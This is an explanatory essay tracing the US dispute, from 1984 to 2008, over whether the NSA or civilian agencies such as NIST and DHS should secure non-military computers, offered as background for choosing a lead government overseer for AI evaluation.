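# The NSA and DHS contest over civilian cybersecurity, and what it shows about choosing a lead overseer for AI

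## What was being divided, and between whom

Since 1984 the United States has argued over which part of its government should protect computers that are neither military nor secret, such as those that process tax returns and pension payments and the privately owned ones that run power stations, banks and telephone networks. The candidates were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, and a civilian body, though which civilian body changed over the years. The job formally went to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and, from 2018, to an agency inside it, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but much of the expertise stayed at the NSA. A similar choice has now come up for artificial intelligence. Defense One (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that in May 2026 Commerce Department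 officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, then left it to the NSA's director to decide which AI models hack well enough to fall under a voluntary testing scheme. By late August the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. People choosing a lead overseer for AI can therefore draw on forty years of results from a dispute that involved several of the same agencies.

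### The agencies

The NSA dates from 1952. It belongs to both the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, and the intelligence community, the agencies that collect and analyse foreign intelligence. It is an awkward candidate mostly because it combines two missions.

The NSA's main mission is signals intelligence, which it defines on its careers site as intelligence from the electronic signals and systems that foreign targets use, including communications systems, radars and weapons. The agency describes the mission as limited to international terrorists and foreign powers, organisations or persons. That limit matters here because defending an American network means looking at American traffic.

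The second mission is to keep foreign governments out of America's own systems. For most of this history officials called it information assurance. The NSA's *Mission & Values* statement notes that the agency now calls it cybersecurity, so documents from 1995 and 2025 may use different names for the same work. The mission is narrower than the new name suggests. The NSA describes it as protecting national security systems, with a focus on weapons and the companies that make them. The agency therefore already defends some private companies, but only those that supply the military.

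DHS is much younger than the NSA. Congress created it with the Homeland Security Act of 25 November 2002, and it soon set up a cybersecurity division. An act of 16 November 2018 turned an existing DHS directorate into an agency, CISA. CISA watches over federal systems and helps the owners of critical infrastructure, and it has no foreign intelligence mission.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the least prominent of the four, is part of the Commerce Department. It writes technical standards, including the security standards that civilian agencies must follow. It doesn't monitor anyone else's network and has no power to make an agency fix anything. People who distrusted the NSA often cited this limited role in calling NIST the obvious alternative, while others cited it as a reason to doubt NIST's capacity.

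### Three territories

"Government cybersecurity" covers three kinds of computer, and different rules apply to each.

The U.S. Code defines a national security system by what it does, regardless of who owns it. A system qualifies if it involves intelligence work, national security codebreaking or codemaking, or the command of military forces, if it is an integral part of a weapon, or if a military or intelligence mission depends on it directly. A system also qualifies if it holds properly classified information under procedures that protect it at all times. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software does not count as mission-critical, so an army payroll system does not qualify merely because the military relies on it. Civilian departments own some national security systems, such as those that hold their classified files.

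Nobody in this history disputed the NSA's role here. The current rules come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, which replaced a 1990 directive. It makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems. The director can send an emergency directive to the head of any agency that runs one, including civilian agencies. But the standing rules are set by an interagency committee, chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff, on which the NSA holds one of four seats.

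Civilian federal networks are the unclassified systems of non-military agencies, mostly under .gov. The U.S. Code splits the work of securing them. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, oversees policy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security sees that agencies carry it out. NIST writes the standards, which the Secretary of Commerce then issues. The same section of the Code excludes all national security systems from DHS's operational powers. It also gives the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence oversight of systems that are not national security systems but whose compromise would cripple the work of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

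Critical infrastructure means the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, banking and telecoms. In the United States, private companies own most of it, and DHS has little power to give them orders. Its emergency directives can reach a contractor's computers, but only the portion that the contractor uses or operates for an agency. DHS can only offer help to a power company with no such contract. Some industries have regulators with their own rules, but the government generally relies on persuasion. The Treasury office that handles the security of the financial sector is typical. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the office as sharing threat information, encouraging baseline protections and coordinating responses to incidents, none of which involves giving orders.

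These borders are legal, and an attacker has no reason to respect them. The same office software, with the same flaw, can run on a general's laptop, at the Social Security Administration and in a rural hospital. An intruder who gets into the hospital may learn how to get into the other two. That was always the best argument for a single defender, and a serious one.

### Five things a lead can do

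A lead agency holds the main responsibility for a task that several agencies share. It may or may not have power over the others, so it helps to break the job into five functions and ask who holds each. This working list follows the powers in the U.S. Code and the June 2026 memorandum fairly closely. The table gives an example of each function and its main holders under those two texts.

| Function | A plain example | Civilian federal networks | National security systems |
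|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Deciding which encryption a tax office must use | NIST writes, the Secretary of Commerce issues | NIST's standards as a minimum unless the interagency committee decides otherwise; the NSA leads on cryptography |
| Inspect | Searching an agency's servers for an intruder | DHS, with or without warning the agency | The NSA, after telling the agency's chief information officer |
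| Receive and share information | Passing on the address of a server that is attacking people | DHS, through a federal incident centre | The NSA, alongside the chief information officers |
| Order fixes | Telling every agency to install a patch by Friday | DHS, through binding and emergency directives | The committee, and the NSA in emergencies |
| Respond to incidents | Sending a team to throw the intruder out | DHS, helping the agency | The agency that owns the system, with the NSA's advice and help |

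Later sections track who held each of these five functions at each stage, because "the NSA lost" or "DHS won" is nearly always true of some functions and false of others.

In the civilian column, DHS can search an agency's network without asking and order the agency to patch it, but it cannot write the standard that the patch is meant to satisfy. Its directives may not conflict with the standards that NIST develops. The separation is deliberate, since the Code specifically denies the Secretary of Homeland Security any power to direct Commerce in writing those standards. The table has no column for private critical infrastructure, where CISA's role is mostly voluntary. CISA will share information with a company, inspect its systems or help after a break-in if the company agrees.

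The functions also differ in how much they ask of the people on the receiving end. A standards writer never has to see anyone's data. An inspector does, and so does anyone who watches traffic for signs of attack. If a spy agency sets a password rule, a citizen loses no privacy. If the same agency reads the traffic flowing into the tax office, she might. So it's possible to be relaxed about the NSA advising on standards and strongly against its monitoring civilian networks, and no inconsistency is involved. (Standards carry a different risk, which comes up below.)

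### The conflict of missions

In 2004 the NSA described its two missions as complementary. Intelligence gave the nation an advantage over its adversaries, information assurance stopped others from gaining one over it, and together they served "information superiority". That description fit well for much of the twentieth century, because armies used their own code machines and a weakness in a Soviet machine did not make an American one less safe.

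Spying on foreign networks can conflict with protecting American ones when both use the same technology. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a brand of router used by a foreign ministry and thousands of American companies. The agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to read the ministry's traffic, but that leaves the American companies exposed to anyone else who finds it. Or it can tell the manufacturer, which will publish a fix for every customer, protecting the ministry as well as the companies.

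The conflict of missions is the clash, inside one agency, between keeping a flaw secret in order to exploit it and disclosing it so that someone can repair it. The conflict doesn't require bad faith, since even an honest official who weighs both sides has to choose, and does so inside an organisation whose main business is collecting intelligence. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in cyberspace, which has its own use for undisclosed flaws.

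The same conflict can affect the setting of standards. An agency whose job includes breaking encryption has a reason to prefer that the world adopt encryption it can break. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has acted on that reason, because the relevant evidence is deliberately kept secret. The conflict also undermines trust. A hospital that reports a break-in to the NSA has to trust that its records will stay with the agency's defenders and never reach its intelligence analysts, and the hospital may doubt this even if the agency is trustworthy.

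The main case for keeping both missions in one agency is that each improves the other. People who break into networks know what a break-in looks like. Intelligence on a foreign hacking group can show defenders what it plans to hit next, and defenders in a separate agency get that information late or censored. The NSA's list of cybersecurity functions begins with warning of cyber threats and also includes combined defensive and offensive operations. Separating the missions would remove much of the conflict, but it would also cut off or slow some of the knowledge that made people want the NSA involved. The hard part of the argument ever since has been judging how large each effect is, and secrecy makes both difficult to measure from outside.

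### Expertise and authority

The difference between authority and expertise also matters in this history, because an agency can easily have one without the other. Authority is what the law allows or requires an agency to do, while expertise is skilled people, tools and, in this field, access to secrets.

The NSA may know that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a civilian agency's unclassified payroll system but has no power to order a repair, while DHS, which can order one the same day, may not know the flaw exists. Outside estimates put the NSA's staff at 30,000 to 40,000, though the government keeps the real number secret and many of those people do intelligence work rather than defence. CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, had about 3,600 staff on 2025 figures. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career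 officials. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that former officials and industry leaders feared CISA could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for attacks that use AI. CISA's legal powers over civilian agencies remain in place.

When one agency has the authority and another has the expertise, a government can give the authority to the experts, which in this case means giving a spy agency power over civilian computers. It can build new expertise in the agency that has the authority, which takes years and means competing with private salaries. Or it can leave both as they are and have the experts help. The third option is the cheapest, but it depends on the expert agency's goodwill. In a small example from the June 2026 memorandum, the NSA may assign staff to the office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, a budget office official,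 to help oversee the national security systems of civilian agencies. With CISA and NIST, the NSA director may only "partner and collaborate".

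## 1984 to 2001: Congress gives unclassified computers to a civilian standards body

The argument began in September 1984, when Ronald Reagan issued the directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of the government's telecommunications and computers. The role extended to civilian agencies then, but today it covers only national security systems.

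As National Manager, the director reviewed and approved all the standards, techniques and equipment that the government used for this purpose. He could examine an agency's systems for weaknesses and review its security budget each year, but he needed the agency head's permission to examine its facilities. He could only advise and assist private companies. The Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988, had written computer standards for civilian agencies, but now it could issue security standards only if a White House steering group approved them. A committee under a Defense Department chairman set operating policy, and 12 of its 22 voting members came from defence and intelligence agencies. Donald Latham, the chairman, pointed out to Congress that the steering group above his committee consisted of cabinet-level civilians.

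The NSA had wanted this arrangement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained a memorandum by Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes Brooks as writing that "NSA engineered" the directive and that it removed the NBS from the job.

### "Sensitive, but unclassified"

Few people objected to the NSA guarding secrets, but the directive caused trouble by extending protection to "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. The idea was reasonable, since facts that are harmless one at a time can give away a secret when a foreign intelligence service collects enough of them. A spy would learn little from one fuel delivery to an air base, but a year of deliveries to every base might show where the air force is preparing to fight. However, the directive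 had no test for when a harmless fact became sensitive, so its reach depended on who interpreted it.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gave mixed assessments of the directive in 1985. In June, GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called it a positive step. In September, GAO told a House committee that the directive's scope was open-ended and could bring the Defense Department into matters unrelated to national security. The department's witness answered that the directive covered only national security information. By October, GAO was complaining that the directive left out sensitive information that was not critical to national security and failed to divide responsibilities between the Defense Department and the civilian agencies.

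On 29 October 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued a policy that defined "sensitive" information to include anything bearing on "other federal government interests". These included economic, financial, industrial and agricultural information, as well as the personal and commercial details that citizens give to the government. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the NBS, told Congress that this covered any data anyone would spend money on. On that reading, the security system run by the Defense Department would cover farm loan applications.

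The policy also alarmed companies that sold information. Mead Data Central ran LEXIS and NEXIS, services that let lawyers and journalists search court rulings and newspapers by computer. According to *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill that became law, some federal officials had shown an interest in restricting or monitoring the use of such databases. They applied the fuel-delivery argument again, since a foreign agent could search NEXIS as easily as a reporter. Jack Simpson, Mead's president, replied that no "magical transformation" happens to public information when someone types it into a computer.

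It's hard to know how far the officials would have extended the NSA's authority. EPIC describes Poindexter's policy as extending it to computers outside the government, but the House committee, writing at the time, recorded only a concern that the policy could reach private contractors. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the committees in charge of the bill. But NSDD-145 stayed in force, and Congress kept working on the bill.

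### The arguments in the hearings

Representative Dan Glickman had introduced the first version of the bill in June 1985. *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, an internal CIA note, records that the NSA opposed the bill and continued to do so after a House committee approved a version a year later. The bill then fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. Glickman reintroduced it in January 1987.

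The NSA's case rested on competence and cost. Latham and Lieutenant General William Odom, the agency's director, testified that the NSA and the Defense Department were already doing most of the work the bill would assign to the NBS, and doing it well, so a second programme would duplicate the first. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to military and private customers, considered the NSA more methodical than the NBS, which he called "laissez faire". Even Kammer, whose bureau stood to gain from the bill, conceded that the NSA had technical skills the NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

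Everyone agreed that civilian agencies needed help with computer security. GAO auditors had surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found that all were vulnerable and only two had adequate staff training. The auditors later reviewed nine agencies that were building important new systems and found that eight had done no risk analysis.

But the same hearings gave a reason to doubt that a spy agency was the right helper. The American Bar Association and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services both reported that computer criminals were usually insiders. The inspector general described a typical offender who was young, had a good reputation at work and thought discovery was unlikely. Expertise in intercepting Soviet communications would not do much to stop a benefits clerk from issuing payments to himself.

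Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the 1965 law on federal computer purchases, said the NSA had "a tendency to classify everything". Glickman objected to the policy's form as much as its content, because officials could write a national security directive without the public notice that a regulation requires. The health department's inspector general testified that he had never seen NSDD-145 and had no say in it, although another official said the drafters had invited every agency to their meetings. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union said the NSA had no public charter, so a citizen would have no way to overturn its decision to label something sensitive.

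The bankers had a more specific complaint, which showed the conflict of missions in practice. Banks protected electronic transfers with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher issued by the NBS. The NSA announced that it would not recertify the cipher after 1988. A security manager at BankAmerica told the committee that this had slowed the adoption of encryption in finance, and many companies suspected the agency of trying to interfere. The NSA may have had sound technical reasons, but a bank could not tell whether the agency was acting on those or on a wish to read its traffic.

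GAO favored the civilian side. Milton Socolar, a senior official there, testified in February 1987 that the directive and Poindexter's policy gave the military "a degree of control that is worrisome" over civilian information. But Socolar (1987), in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, warned that the NBS would need much greater capability to do the job and that civilian officials could also overuse the "sensitive" label. He asked Congress to state outright that the bill changed nothing under the Freedom of Information Act.

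### What the 1987 Act did

The White House gave way on the main point in May 1987. Its budget director, James Miller, wrote to the committee that the NBS would treat the NSA's technical guidelines as advisory and that the Commerce Department could depart from them where civilian agencies needed something different. Reagan signed the *Computer Security Act of 1987* on 8 January 1988.

The Act made the NBS responsible for security standards on federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. It did not cover classified systems or the military and intelligence systems that other laws already treated separately. The Secretary of Commerce issued the standards and could make them compulsory. The NBS had to draw on the NSA's guidelines only to the extent that it judged them suitable. The NSA also got at least one seat on a new advisory board and the right to comment on agencies'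 security plans. The House committee stated that the bill cancelled the NSA's authority under NSDD-145 over unclassified systems.

Two other provisions addressed concerns raised in the hearings. Only the President could overrule a standard, and he could not delegate that power. If he used it, he had to notify Congress and publish the fact. Socolar had asked for the other provision, under which nothing in the Act allowed an agency to withhold information that the public could already request, or to control privately owned databases.

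Congress gave the NBS little responsibility beyond standards, though. The bureau could help agencies that asked, but it could not inspect them, and the committee's report specifically denied it any enforcement role. Agencies had to train their staff, write security plans and send the plans to the NBS and the NSA for advice. Only the budget office could reject a plan. The committee also expected that office to oversee how agencies carried out their plans, but the Act gave it no inspectors.

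The budget was small as well. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new work would cost the NBS $4 million to $5 million a year, assuming continuing help from the Defense Department's computer security centre. The office expected agencies to need about 250 specialists in time, at roughly $15 million a year. The government kept the NSA's budget secret, so outsiders could not compare the two properly, but Kammer's admission about skills suggests a large gap. A later NIST bulletin offered agencies detailed technical assistance if they reimbursed NIST's costs.

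Agencies had until January 1989 to submit their plans. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) found that 50 of 85 had submitted all of them and another 17 reported having no sensitive systems. A joint team from NIST and the NSA reviewed the plans that year (NIST 1990). GAO then examined ten civilian agencies, and its *Computer Security* (1990) concluded that the planning and review process had done little to strengthen security. Agency officials told GAO that it had only made managers more aware of the subject. In 1992 staff from the budget office, NIST and the NSA visited 28 agencies, but GAO's *Answers to Posthearing Questions* explains that these visits were not audits because nobody tested whether the controls worked.

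### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989 Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, and Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, signed an agreement on how to carry out the Act. Kammer told reporters that it provided "a structure for discussions" where national security and civilian interests conflicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). EPIC describes the agreement as an attempt to give back to the NSA what Congress had taken away.

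The agreement set up a working group with three members from each agency. The group would review all technical security techniques planned for sensitive information before the public saw them, to ensure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not resolve a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the President. Nobody could act on the matter until it was resolved.

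With half the seats, NSA staff could not outvote NIST on a standard, but they could stop work on it by deadlocking the vote. Under the Act, a President who disliked a standard had to overrule it publicly after Commerce had issued it, whereas under the memorandum NSA staff could block one in a closed meeting before anyone outside knew that NIST had proposed it.

Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, presented GAO's main objection, that the agreement seemed to give the NSA more than the advisory role in the Act, with a route to the President that bypassed the required notice to Congress. He also found that NIST had made smaller concessions, agreeing to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer products without evaluating them itself and to ask for the NSA's help on all matters of encryption. The memorandum listed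 research programmes for the NSA and no corresponding ones for NIST.

NIST officials read the clause as covering only proposed research projects, and they told GAO that the NSA had presented compelling reasons for an early look. Socolar replied that even on this reading the NSA could delay work that NIST thought worthwhile. But he noted that the memorandum did not bind the Secretary of Commerce, and that a determined Secretary could still keep control. That seems right, and it points to the weakness in the Act, which was that NIST could legally refuse the NSA but depended on it for the knowledge it would need to do so.

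On 5 July 1990 President George H. W. Bush further reduced the NSA's role on paper by signing National Security Directive 42, which replaced NSDD-145 and confined the National Manager to national security systems. The directive brought presidential policy into line with the Act and remained in force until the June 2026 memorandum replaced it. The government classified the text. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who later led EPIC, requested a copy in September 1990, and the National Security Council (1992) released part of it in April 1992.

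### Digital signatures and the Clipper chip

NIST's dependence on the NSA mattered most in encryption. A digital signature lets the recipient of an electronic document check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. In 1991 NIST proposed a Digital Signature Standard for the government, using a method that NSA cryptographers had designed. Much of the computer industry preferred a rival method called RSA. Critics complained that the proposed keys were too short, and NIST allowed longer ones before adopting the standard in 1994.

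NIST had some influence over the result, though the NSA still did the designing. According to an NSA statement reproduced in PRIVACY Forum, an online digest, the NSA preferred centralised trusted centres but designed changes to the standard because NIST had asked for a more decentralised approach.

The Clipper chip did more damage. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a telephone chip that would scramble conversations with a strong cipher from the NSA. The government would keep a copy of the key to every chip, split between NIST and the Treasury Department, so that police with a court order could combine the halves and listen. Supporters argued that strong encryption would otherwise block lawful wiretaps. Opponents didn't want the government holding keys to private conversations, and they couldn't check the cipher because the NSA kept it secret. NIST nonetheless issued it as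 a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the key-recovery feature and still use the cipher. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a couple of years.

EPIC, a campaign group, attributes both the signature standard and the Clipper chip to the joint working group of 1989. It does so in a single sentence, and the working group may have been only one of several channels. Either way, NIST had promised to consult the NSA on all encryption in the memorandum that set up the working group, so both projects were in line with that agreement.

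Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was studying the security of unclassified networks at the time. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), the office's report, explained that the attention to Clipper had led it to look harder at how the government regulated encryption and developed standards based on it. Clipper showed that a standard can carry a civilian agency's name without being civilian. For people who had supported NIST as the alternative to the NSA, it was worse than an open NSA project, because NIST had put its own reputation behind a cipher it could not let outsiders examine. A similar suspicion arose in 2013 over a NIST standard for generating random numbers.

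Clinton created a Security Policy Board in 1994, and EPIC reports that the board recommended merging all government computer security under the NSA. The merger would have undone the 1987 Act, but it didn't happen. Members of the House tried instead to strengthen NIST with the House Committee on Science's *Computer Security Enhancement Act of 1997* (1997), which also never became law.

### Infrastructure, the FBI and FIDNET

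The Act covered the government's own computers, but by the mid-1990s the threat had spread well beyond them. The Office of Technology Assessment described hackers who broke into 34 Defense Department sites between April 1990 and May 1991 by going through university, government and commercial systems on the Internet. A defender who could see only one of these kinds of network would miss most of such an attack.

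Clinton responded in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, on critical infrastructure. It gave each industry a civilian agency to work with, such as the Treasury for banks and the Energy Department for electricity, and encouraged companies to form centres to share warnings. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center would gather information on attacks, issue warnings and coordinate the response.

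The FBI was a domestic agency, which avoided the objection to the NSA, but its investigators want to preserve evidence and keep a case quiet until they can make an arrest, while other potential victims want to hear about the attack immediately. A bank that reported a break-in also invited a criminal investigation on its premises and risked unwanted publicity.

The administration then planned a monitoring system for civilian agencies, the Federal Intrusion Detection Network, or FIDNET. Sensors on agency networks would look for signs of an attack and send alerts to a team at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency. That team would pass evidence of crimes to the FBI's centre. A draft reached the press in July 1999, and civil liberties groups objected that the government would be watching citizens' dealings with agencies and passing the results to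 the police. They also feared that the system would spread to private networks, though officials insisted that it would cover only government systems. House appropriators moved to block its funding, and it was never built.

The FIDNET proposal failed even though the NSA was not going to run it. The standards fight of the 1980s had been largely about which agency was in charge. But FIDNET involved monitoring traffic, and having a civilian operator was not enough to win people's trust, at least while a police agency would receive the information.

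By 2001 the five functions for civilian federal networks were in these hands:

| Function | Who held it in 2001 | What the holder lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | NIST wrote them, the Secretary of Commerce issued them | Independence from the NSA in encryption |
| Inspect | Each agency and its own inspector general | Any outside inspector with a right of entry |
| Receive and share information | The FBI's centre, and a small incident centre at the GSA | Sensors on agency networks, and power to make companies report |
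| Order fixes | Nobody; the budget office could reject a plan or press an agency through its budget | Power to order a specific repair |
| Respond to incidents | The affected agency, with help from the GSA, and the FBI for crimes | A team large enough for a government-wide attack |

The NSA kept its authority over national security systems and could still advise civilian agencies that asked. Private companies could choose whether to report an attack to the FBI's centre.

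## 2002 to 2008: DHS gets the task without the means

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put the civilian side of cybersecurity into a new department, DHS, whose main job was to stop terrorists. The FBI gave up its warning centre to DHS, while NIST remained responsible for standards and the NSA for national security systems. DHS had no foreign codes to break, so the main objection to the NSA didn't apply to it. But it had to build much of its expertise from scratch, and six years later it was still struggling to hire people.

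### What Congress and the White House assigned

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005) summarises the three documents that set DHS's duties. In the Homeland Security Act of 2002, Congress gave the department the lead in preventing terrorist attacks, making the country less vulnerable to them and limiting the damage. For critical infrastructure, DHS had to write a national protection plan, recommend protective measures and pass on information that could help others prevent an attack. In February 2003 the White House issued the *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, which named DHS as the central coordinator. In December 2003 President George W. Bush replaced Clinton's 1998 infrastructure directive with one that made DHS the "focal point" for securing cyberspace. These duties amounted to planning, advising and passing on information, and none included the power to give orders.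 Other departments kept responsibility for their own industries.

In the month the strategy came out, Bush also abolished a more senior coordinating post, that of his special adviser on cyberspace. The adviser chaired a presidential board that had overseen the government's work on infrastructure security since October 2001, and Bush dissolved the board too. In June 2003 DHS created the National Cyber Security Division to lead the work, inside a directorate that also handled terrorism intelligence and the physical protection of infrastructure. The government's lead official on civilian cybersecurity was then a division director who worked under an under secretary.

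GAO describes the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center as the division's predecessor. The Act also moved the National Communications System, an interagency group that plans emergency telecommunications, into DHS, but it stayed outside the new division.

The division's operating arm was the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), a 24-hour centre that worked with industry to collect reports of attacks and publish warnings. Staff from the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and two other agencies worked in a branch of the division that handled law enforcement and intelligence. An official told GAO that at least twice, intelligence agencies had found a problem they wanted to make public but could not describe without exposing their sources, and the division helped them write an alert that left out the sensitive parts. Supporters of a civilian lead with expert help had this kind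 of cooperation in mind, though two cases are a small sample.

### The power to order a repair

Of the five functions, DHS was strongest in receiving and sharing information. The Federal Information Security Management Act required civilian agencies to report security incidents to a single federal centre, and US-CERT filled that role. Reporting stayed voluntary for companies. The director of the CERT centres at Carnegie Mellon University, which had collected incident reports for years, estimated that as many as 80 percent of incidents went unreported, mostly because the victims hadn't noticed the break-in or didn't want to admit it.

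DHS could respond to incidents only when the victim asked, and it had no right to inspect an agency's computers. By 2008 it could see records of traffic at 16 agencies through EINSTEIN, an early monitoring system, but it did not directly monitor any private network. NIST still wrote the standards.

The most serious gap was the lack of authority to order fixes. GAO's *Cyber Analysis And Warning* (2008) reports that US-CERT was responsible for responding to national incidents but could not compel any agency or organisation to act.

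After 2003, US-CERT could publish advice to install a security patch, but it could not make even a small federal agency follow it. A computer worm called Slammer had already shown why this mattered. In January 2003, a few months before DHS created its cybersecurity division, Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers worldwide within ten minutes. It put one bank's cash machines out of action for hours, disrupted an emergency call centre and disabled a safety monitoring system at a nuclear plant for nearly five hours. The worm spread too fast for any alert to reach people in time. A patch that would have protected them had been available since July 2002, but many had not installed it.

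### The 2005 review

GAO's auditors worked on their first full review of the division from July 2004 to April 2005. They grouped the overlapping duties in the three documents into 13 key responsibilities, including a national plan, threat assessments, warnings, recovery planning, research and training. DHS officials agreed that the 13 were important. The auditors then compared these responsibilities with the department's plans and activities, interviewed officials at six other federal departments and agencies and representatives of four industries, and watched a regional security exercise.

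GAO found that DHS had started work on all 13 of its cybersecurity responsibilities and had fully addressed none. Route Fifty reported the finding under the headline *Auditors, solons say DHS is 0-for-13 on cybersecurity* (2005). DHS had issued an interim national plan in February 2005, but it lacked detailed cybersecurity plans for each industry. DHS had helped intelligence agencies write a classified estimate of cyber threats, but it had not carried out the national threat assessment that the strategy called for. It also had no plan for restoring the Internet's main functions after an attack.

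The score makes the division look worse than it was. The division was less than two years old when the auditors finished, and a duty such as promoting awareness can never be completed. More than 270,000 people had subscribed to its alerts, and it had run exercises in several states.

The interviews reflect worse on DHS than the score does. A water industry official said that when representatives called DHS about a possible terrorist threat, staff told them to "watch the news". Treasury officials wanted relevant and timely feedback on the incidents they reported. Federal and private officials said that most of US-CERT's alerts lacked essential details or repeated public information.

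Companies were also reluctant to share information with DHS. A 2002 law protected sensitive infrastructure information from public disclosure if a company gave it to the department voluntarily. Few companies used it, because they didn't know which other agencies DHS might pass the information to, including their own regulators. Bankers told GAO that the protection was unclear and had not overcome the lack of trust. The reluctance continued even though the job had moved to a department with a different mission from the FBI, whose interest in prosecutions had been an easy explanation for it in the 1990s. Companies that worried about where DHS might send their data would probably have worried at least as much about the NSA.

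DHS replied in a letter of 3 May 2005, agreeing that much remained to be done but rejecting the implication that its problems had prevented significant results. It accepted GAO's recommendation to set priorities together with industry and other agencies. It rejected two others, which asked for a ranked list of steps to fix its underlying problems and for ways to measure progress, saying that its strategic plan already contained both. GAO answered that the plan had no initiatives to stabilise the organisation or build its authority. DHS also argued that a new organisation should first measure whether its programmes had started on time, which is a fair point about the early years. Three years later, GAO wrote that DHS had provided no evidence of acting on its recommendations.

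### US-CERT in 2008

The second review, from June 2007 to July 2008, was narrower and examined how well US-CERT could detect attacks and warn people. GAO visited or questioned organisations that already did this work, including military watch centres, the Energy Department, security companies and industry groups. It listed 15 attributes of a good warning centre, under four headings, based on what these organisations had in common, and asked them to comment on the list. It then compared US-CERT's documents and operations with the attributes.

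| Heading | Attributes | What US-CERT could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 5 | Gather traffic records from 16 agencies, plus outside reports | Its own risk assessments, and a view across the country's infrastructure |
| Analysis | 4 | Study malicious code, with about 1.5 million samples in part of one year | Capacity for many incidents at once, and a way to predict attacks |
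| Warning | 3 | Send alerts to several audiences | Alerts that were consistently timely and useful |
| Response | 3 | Send two specialist teams to agencies that asked | Legal power to compel action, and enough teams for a national attack |

GAO's tables list something missing or unfinished under each of the 15 attributes. In its summary, GAO credits US-CERT with at least part of every attribute, but the tables give it no credit for assessing risks.

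The standard was biased against US-CERT. Several of the model organisations, such as the Navy's centre, defend networks that their own institution runs, so they can see everything on them and order someone to unplug a machine. US-CERT was marked down for not seeing private networks whose owners had no duty to show it anything. Those marks reflect the limits of its legal powers more than the quality of its work.

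Officials at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the industry centres, which had strong teams of their own, said that US-CERT's alerts typically contained nothing new to them. Organisations with weaker teams found some alerts extremely timely, especially the restricted ones. US-CERT probably helped the people who most needed help, though it could not demonstrate this. In the 2007 fiscal year it issued 353 notes on software weaknesses and 39 technical alerts, but its officials told GAO that they didn't know who used them, apart from an occasional message of thanks.

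Secrecy explains part of the delay. If an alert drew on classified information or a police investigation, the agency that owned the information had to approve its release, which could add days. A university security official said that alerts generally arrived a day or two after they might have helped. Often nobody at the threatened organisation had a security clearance high enough to hear the details. In some organisations only senior executives had clearances, and they couldn't always explain the threat to the technicians who had to deal with it. Putting a civilian agency in charge did not loosen these rules, because the intelligence agencies still owned the classified information.

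DHS accepted nine of GAO's ten recommendations in a letter of 2 July 2008 but objected to the criticism of its alerts. It said GAO had generalised unfairly about all of US-CERT's products, and that US-CERT relied on industry centres and state governments to keep their contact lists accurate. It also cited its help to Estonia, whose government websites were attacked in 2007. US-CERT and its partners identified more than 2,500 sources of the attack in 21 NATO countries. The example supports DHS's claim that it could coordinate across borders but doesn't address the complaint about slow warnings at home.

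### Money, legal power and rank

Too little money, a lack of legal power and a low rank inside DHS all weakened the division. These problems have different remedies, and the evidence for each is different, though people often treat them as one.

The division's early trouble came more from DHS's poor management of hiring and contracts than from a lack of money. In 2005 GAO listed seven obstacles to the division's work, and a shortage of funds was not among them. Some job candidates gave up because hiring took too long. Key contractors sometimes worked without pay while they waited for DHS to renew their contracts, and one vendor refused to provide services because DHS had repeatedly failed to pay. A bigger budget would not have fixed any of these problems, though the accounts come from officials and GAO did not count the cases.

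By 2008 money mattered more. US-CERT had two teams that could examine compromised computers on site, and its officials said it would need at least three more to handle an attack on many organisations at once. That January Bush launched a classified national cybersecurity initiative, which brought US-CERT another $115 million for fiscal 2008, much of it for EINSTEIN. GAO reported approval for 80 new positions, 30 for government staff and 50 for contractors, though DHS's letter mentions 35 additional federal employees. DHS had not filled all the new positions when GAO finished its review.

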